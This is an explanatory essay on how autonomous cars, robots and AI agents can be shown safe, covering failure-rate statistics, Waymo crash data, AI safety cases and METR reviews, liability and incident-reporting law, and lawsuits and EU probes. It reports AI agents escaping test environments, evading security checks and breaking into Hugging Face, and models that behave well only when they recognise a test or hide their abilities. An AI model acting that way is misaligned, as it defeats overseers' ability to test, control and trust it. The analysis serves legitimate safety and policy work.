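Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Using the more exact value of 2.996 instead of 3, the necessary distance is

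*n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles*

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 274 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if another driver had caused it. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, which requires observing about 96 deaths, would take 8.8 billion miles.

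Showing that the hospital robot's stop function meets the weakest requirement for SIL 3 would take 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single robot.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive. For example, three hundred million miles driven in sunshine would provide little evidence about the rate in snow.

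### Four replies to the argument

Makers could count less severe crashes, which are much more common. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one. But this evidence can be used to estimate the risk of deaths only if minor and fatal crashes occur in a fixed ratio, and that ratio may not be the same for a machine as for people. A car that brakes early in ordinary traffic might have few minor crashes and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

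Another option is to drive most of the miles in simulation. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, places simulation between physical tests, which are realistic but can hardly be exhaustive, and mathematical proofs, which are precise but may apply only to a simplified model of the robot. It recommends combining all three and comparing their results. A simulator can run a billion miles in a reasonable time, which would put an upper limit on the death rate of 0.3 per 100 million miles, but only in the situations its programmers included. A simulator built on the assumptions of Uber's designers would have left out the woman in Tempe, who was not at a marked crossing.

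Prior evidence can shorten the tests considerably. Suppose an assessor thinks a new car either causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles or has a serious flaw and causes 10. The car then drives 20 million miles without a death. A good car would do so about 90% of the time and a flawed one about 14% of the time. If the assessor started with a 10% chance of a flaw, that chance falls to 1.6%. If the assessor started with even odds, it falls only to 13%. The test therefore reveals a very bad car quickly, but much of the assessor's confidence in a car that passes comes from the evidence behind the starting odds, such as a record with a similar car or a thorough review of the design.

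Without such evidence, confidence grows slowly. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that someone who starts with almost no idea of a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for a given time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Run-time monitoring seems the most promising of these replies, because it changes what engineers have to prove. The white paper recommends a "governor" for learned components, like the separate controller that can limit a humanoid robot's movements. Suppose the hospital robot's learned component plans a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the governor fails to block one in 10,000 of these. Dangerous movements then get through once in 10 million hours. Engineers could never observe that rate directly, but they can test the governor on 30,000 dangerous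 plans. If it blocks them all, the rule of three supports the figure of 1 in 10,000.

This works only if the invented plans resemble the real ones and the governor can detect hazards the planner misses. If both rely on the scanner that misses the stretcher because it scans underneath it, the governor will approve the plans it should block.

### What a software update does to earlier evidence

The rule of three assumes that the same system drives every mile, but makers of driverless cars keep changing the software. An update that corrects one error may introduce another, so a clean record under the old version does not directly establish an upper limit on the new version's failure rate.

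Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. The total up to March was more than 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so the cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month from April to June. If a company with this mileage replaced its software every month, no version would drive much more than 17 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the death rate could still be as high as about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

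Discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions would be too strict. A new map of one car park hardly affects how a car brakes for pedestrians, and engineers can replay recorded situations to check whether a new version responds differently. Retraining a neural network is harder to judge because it can change responses to scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining. A maker could keep the emergency braking system separate and unchanged between versions, so that the earlier miles still count as evidence about at least that system.

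### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo's record is now long enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries with human drivers. The company publishes its crash rates in five areas, alongside an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance there.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
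| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Seven of the crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. The smallest clear improvement in injuries was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. In many of these, another driver may have hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

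The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury figure, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

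Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and the difference is easy to overlook. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A crash involving Waymo's fleet normally includes only one of its vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

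Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, although it publishes the data and several peer-reviewed papers on the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged from the description of each remaining crash whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 22% met this standard, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself.

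By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. Results for single cities vary more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. This is partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries, and probably partly because Waymo adjusted for districts. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

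IIHS criticizes the data system more than the cars. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The IIHS study also depends on mileage that Waymo chose to release.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average covers people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right benchmark for estimating how Waymo changes the number of injuries in a city, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different figure. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow, and the available mileage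 data do not allow an adjustment for time of day.

Crash rates leave out some harm. The taxis that stalled in San Francisco during the power cut delayed an ambulance and fire crews, but crash rates do not count such delays.

Waymo's figures can also be used to check how well minor crashes predict serious ones. They imply about 183 injury crashes, of which three involved a serious injury or death. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, about 58 of them serious. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, roughly three times the actual number.

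Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper limit of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the 21 for human drivers. The risk of death is harder to judge, because if just one of the three crashes was fatal, the upper limit for fatal crashes is 1.7 per 100 million miles, still above the 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used. That national figure includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough comparison for city driving.

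Injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a bad update. In a month of 17 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 11 injury crashes at their average rate and about 64 at the human rate. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be noticeable within weeks, but only after crashes had injured people.

### Safety cases for AI agents

Waymo uses its crash statistics as a check after release. Before release, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can identify the weakest step.

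For an AI agent, the main claim may be that the agent is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try to cause one. Safeguards and good training also lower the escape hazard in the competing-hazards model.

Software agents are cheaper to test than cars. A company can run an agent 30,000 times in an afternoon, and if it never leaves its permitted scope, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 runs on how often it will. But this calculation requires the tests to resemble real use. Unlike a car, an agent may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave more carefully. If it behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, the 30,000 runs give no upper bound on how often it will leave its scope when working for a customer. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors,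 Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe behaviour of this kind as a major practical problem for safety testing and call for evaluations that still work when a model recognises them and might hide its abilities or aims.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made an early argument of this type for a set of released models. They put the risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also judged the risk to be low, citing experience with earlier models and the limits of the models' abilities.

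Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument about misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies in a model that conflict with what its developers intended. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a second model, and consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
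3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects the model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to certain contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects behaviour generally.
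7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The sixth claim is noticeably weaker than the fifth. If a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic would have only moderate confidence in its safeguards. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that such a model is very unlikely and that it would be bad at hiding what it does.

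Anthropic bases its judgement that such misalignment is "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence: earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way these particular models were trained, and tests of the finished models. It describes each kind as making the misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely. As with backup computers, the combined evidence is weaker if all four kinds could fail for the same reason. Two tests that each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time would both miss it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they always missed it together because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

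METR published its review of this argument in October, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

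Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR says the review's conclusions did not change during publication. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in the safeguards.

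*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to speak of outside groups "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. On this view, METR's agreement with Anthropic is an informed judgement about Anthropic's own judgement. By contrast, an inspector who checks a stop function against SIL 2 can at least compare its failure rate with a limit.

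It is easier to test whether a model is capable of causing serious harm than to find out what it would do if nobody were watching. Testers can set it a difficult task and see whether it succeeds, provided that it is not deliberately failing. But developers are trying to make models more capable, and an argument that a model is safe because of its limited capabilities stops holding once it can cause such harm.

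METR has also examined the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its case on this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, in which case a threshold might give very little warning.

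## Legal duties, incident reporting and liability

If nobody could have listed a machine's harmful act in advance, its developer may argue after an accident that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called this the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument has four steps:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and controlled what caused it.
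2. Nobody could have foreseen this act, because the machine learned its behaviour.
3. Nobody controlled the machine when it acted.
4. The machine itself cannot be to blame, because punishing a machine makes no sense.

Therefore nobody is to blame.

### Testing the argument

Strict liability lets victims recover compensation without proving that anyone did wrong. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay the person it bites, however strong the cage was. In many countries, even careful manufacturers have to pay for injuries caused by their defective products. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, relies on both strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land (2026).

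The second step is weak in most negligence cases, because the defendant only has to foresee the general kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for whether someone should have taken a precaution. Leaving it out is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a separate database for a programming agent costs $2,000 a year, and without it the agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying records worth $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so a careful operator would pay for the database. The operator does not need to know which command would delete the records. But the test needs a probability, and a defendant can argue that nobody knew it.

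The third step is wrong about when control matters. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day cannot control the sparks but can choose when to light it. Similarly, an operator chooses an agent's permissions and can monitor how it uses them. The duty to monitor becomes stricter after a warning. OpenAI's agents caused an outage on 4 July 2026, a week before they broke into Hugging Face, so the company already had reason to watch them closely before the break-in.

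Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

The gap is widest in criminal law. Hacking offences usually require that a person intended to enter the system, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had carried it out, prosecutors could have charged the employee.

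Blame sometimes falls on the person closest to the accident. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

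### Duties as of early December 2026

| Law | Duties before an incident | Duties after an incident | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight | Report within 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Mostly from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
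| EU Machinery Regulation | Assess risks, limit the machine's actions, keep safety records | Correct dangerous machines and inform the authorities | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None directly | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| US crash-reporting order | None | Report serious crashes within 5 days and lesser ones monthly | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 |
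| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in, for example, road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity. A program that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst pipe is a safety component. It is less clear whether an agent that runs the pumps from day to day also qualifies. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the Act's definition, but the preamble describes safety components as systems that infrastructure can function without.

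These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published that July, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to meet them only if their designs change significantly. An existing controller could therefore run a waterworks for years without meeting them.

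The start date of the duty to report serious incidents is less clear. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty is in the ninth chapter, so it formally began in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them was postponed, so companies probably do not have to report until December 2027. Even then, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance would have infrastructure companies that already report incidents under the EU's cybersecurity law report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This is meant to avoid duplicate reports, but the report of a blackout caused by AI would then go to the cybersecurity authority, which might not pass it on to the AI regulator.

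Factory robots come mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The law firm Cooley explains that the Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties for machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply from August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation already requires the control system of a machine whose behaviour evolves to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body must check it before sale. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers a neural network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. Manufacturers must also enable a log of changes to safety software and keep it for five years. After an accident like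 the American one in 2019, in which a closed area had been opened to a guided vehicle, such a log would help to establish who had opened it.

### Who pays for a defective product

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Suppose a humanoid robot bought in 2027 pours hot soup on a child. The family has to show that the robot was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely. The manufacturer also remains responsible for updates it controls.

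Unforeseeability is a defence only in a narrow form. A manufacturer does not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available when the robot was under the manufacturer's control. This test is stricter than asking what the manufacturer itself knew. By 2016, researchers had described robots that hide messes, so the maker of a cleaning robot could hardly call that shortcut undiscoverable. Countries may also exclude the defence for some products.

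The directive applies only to products sold after 9 December 2026 and protects only natural persons. It covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. If a programming agent deletes a company's customer database, the company would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

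### Reporting in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash-reporting order applies to crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The company must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Crashes that cause only property damage above $1,000 go into a monthly report. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.

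California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest AI models and defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

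The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did not cause a catastrophe, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents evaded automatic security checks, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The Australian Medicare incident is even less likely to qualify. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to notify California by 27 August, 15 days after recording it. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency about two weeks after that date.

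None of these reporting duties requires a developer to warn an organisation whose systems the developer's agent has broken into. Reports go to a government office, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. Privacy laws may require a warning to the people affected if personal data leaks, but they do not help the owner of a portal that holds only spending statistics, who needs to know about the weakness to fix it.

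### What aviation does differently

Aviation requires accident reports too, but it also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

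The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator waives penalties for anyone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the person had another violation in the previous five years.

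| | Aviation's confidential system | AI and robot reporting laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Companies |
| What starts a report | A mistake or a danger somebody noticed | Usually harm, or a crash |
| Who receives it | A research agency | A regulator or another government office |
| Protection for the reporter | Anonymity, and often no penalty | Usually none for the company |

The Commission has made clear that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects companies much less than waiving penalties would, because a company that reports a near miss may still give a regulator the first evidence for a fine. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also runs a confidential tool for whistleblowers, according to the European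 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers. But whistleblowing usually means accusing an employer, unlike a pilot's report of a misread altitude, which is mostly an admission of the pilot's own mistake.

Aviation protects pilots who report mistakes, and those pilots have a strong reason to want the problem corrected because they will usually be on board the next flight. A developer given the same immunity might report an incident and carry on as before. It would therefore be safer to protect individual engineers, and to protect companies only for unintentional events that harmed nobody outside the company.

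### Events outside these duties

These laws do not cover many of the events from which engineers could learn the most. The federal crash order does not cover a taxi that stalls and delays an ambulance for 40 minutes unless the stall contributes to a collision, though state regulators can ask for such data. The order probably does not cover pavement delivery robots either, because federal law defines motor vehicles as those made mainly for public roads. Incidents involving software agents can also fall outside these laws because nobody is injured, as when an agent deletes a company's records, or because there is no loss, as when an agent tries but fails to open a payroll folder.

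Workplace injuries and medical devices have older reporting systems, so a robot that breaks a worker's arm is much more likely to appear in official records than a software agent that hacks into a government website. Under the AI Act, disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to count as a serious incident. A 12-hour power cut in a city may therefore not qualify, although it could still count if someone died or property was seriously damaged.

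### Tracing an agent to its operator

A duty is hard to enforce if nobody knows whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor. The victim can see the agent's actions and the network addresses it used. The vendor, which hosts the language model, can see the text that went into and out of the model and which account sent it, but not what the agent then did to other people's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI's models were behind it. The two companies found the connection only when their separate investigations came together.

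Chocron and colleagues propose marking what the agent reads. Suppose an agent is flooding a shop with refund requests:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code in the shop's reply.
2. The agent reads the reply and passes it to its language model, so the code enters the vendor's logs.
3. The authority gives the vendor the code and the few minutes in which the agent read it.
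4. The vendor searches those minutes and finds the account.

The short period keeps the search manageable. If a vendor handles 100 million model calls a day, five minutes contain about 350,000 of them.

A malicious operator could have another program rewrite every message before it reaches the model, which would remove the code. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the mark in the message's meaning, for example in an unusual combination of topic and tone that the agent has to understand in order to reply. Removing the mark would also remove what the agent needs for its task. They report near-perfect detection when the operator is not trying to hide, and good resistance to attempts to evade it.

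The method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private computers, and it depends on the vendor keeping logs and searching them honestly. It works best while the agent is still active. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds has finished before anyone can plant a code, though the vendor could perhaps search its logs for distinctive text the agent had already read. Even if a trace identifies an account, the account holder may be another victim, if someone stole the password or hijacked the agent.

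### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit alleges unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. Both claims rest on general laws that are much older than the rules on AI.

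According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

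The state's case challenges the second and third steps of the responsibility-gap argument. Bonta says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first reply could help the state, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. The safeguards matter more to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI was careful in July.

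The nuisance claim may be the harder one to prove, because the state has to show a danger to the public and the agents broke into a private company. Boone reports that Bonta bases the claim on risks to critical infrastructure and institutions. California courts have interpreted nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeal court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court interpreted its own state's nuisance law more narrowly and overturned a judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

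The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

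### The Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of test environments. Bloomberg's sources say the investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It made the requests after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

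The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that does not comply risks a fine. Another lawyer, quoted by MLex (2026), therefore appears to be wrong in maintaining that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market.

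The main dispute is over whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were testing in environments they believed were isolated. Critics reply that an agent attacking a real company is in the real world, whatever its developer believed. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty" and wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to be broad.

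The exemption seems weakest for models that were already on sale. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were unfiltered copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could argue that the unfiltered version was a separate research model. If a court accepted this, developers could avoid the rules by removing a model's safeguards, which is unlikely to be what legislators intended. OpenAI has a better argument for the other agents, which were copies of an unreleased model.

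A narrow exemption might also discourage researchers from doing necessary tests on dangerous models before release, because it would subject them to heavy duties. But the strictest rules apply only to the most advanced models, whose developers can usually afford to contain them. The timing of the break-in may cause another difficulty, because it happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines under them.

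### Banning combinations of robot capabilities

Some risks may be too large to leave to compensation and fines after the event. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider robots that run artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. They mainly fear that a hostile state, or an AI with harmful aims, could take over many robots at once through a shared weakness. Such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from attacking people or infrastructure.

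Vermeer and colleagues would base bans on a robot's combination of capabilities. Mobility, dexterous hands and a computer powerful enough to run AGI are each useful, but a hijacked robot with all three could do nearly anything a person could, whereas a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do little. They would ban armed, generally capable robots for all civilian use. Other limits would depend on the place, so a cleaning robot would be legal in an office but not in a military command centre. They also suggest that manufacturers should have to justify each additional capability, and that robots might accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station.

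They concede that the capabilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable, and that few restrictions, if any, would leave economic competitiveness unharmed. A ban needs agreement that the danger outweighs the benefit, and they expect such agreement to be rare. Rogue manufacturers could ignore a ban, honest ones might design robots that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might be unable to check so many machines.

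Some of the limits could create new dangers. A robot without a powerful onboard computer may depend on a model in a data centre, so a lost connection could stop thousands of robots at once, as probably happened to the taxis in Wuhan. Updating robots only at charging stations would also delay urgent safety corrections for those still at work.

There is no record of an attack on this scale, and none of the accidents in factories, streets or hospitals required a robot with all three capabilities. The proposal to leave out unnecessary capabilities, such as hands that can open a medicine cabinet on a robot that only carries laundry, has more immediate support because it also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes.
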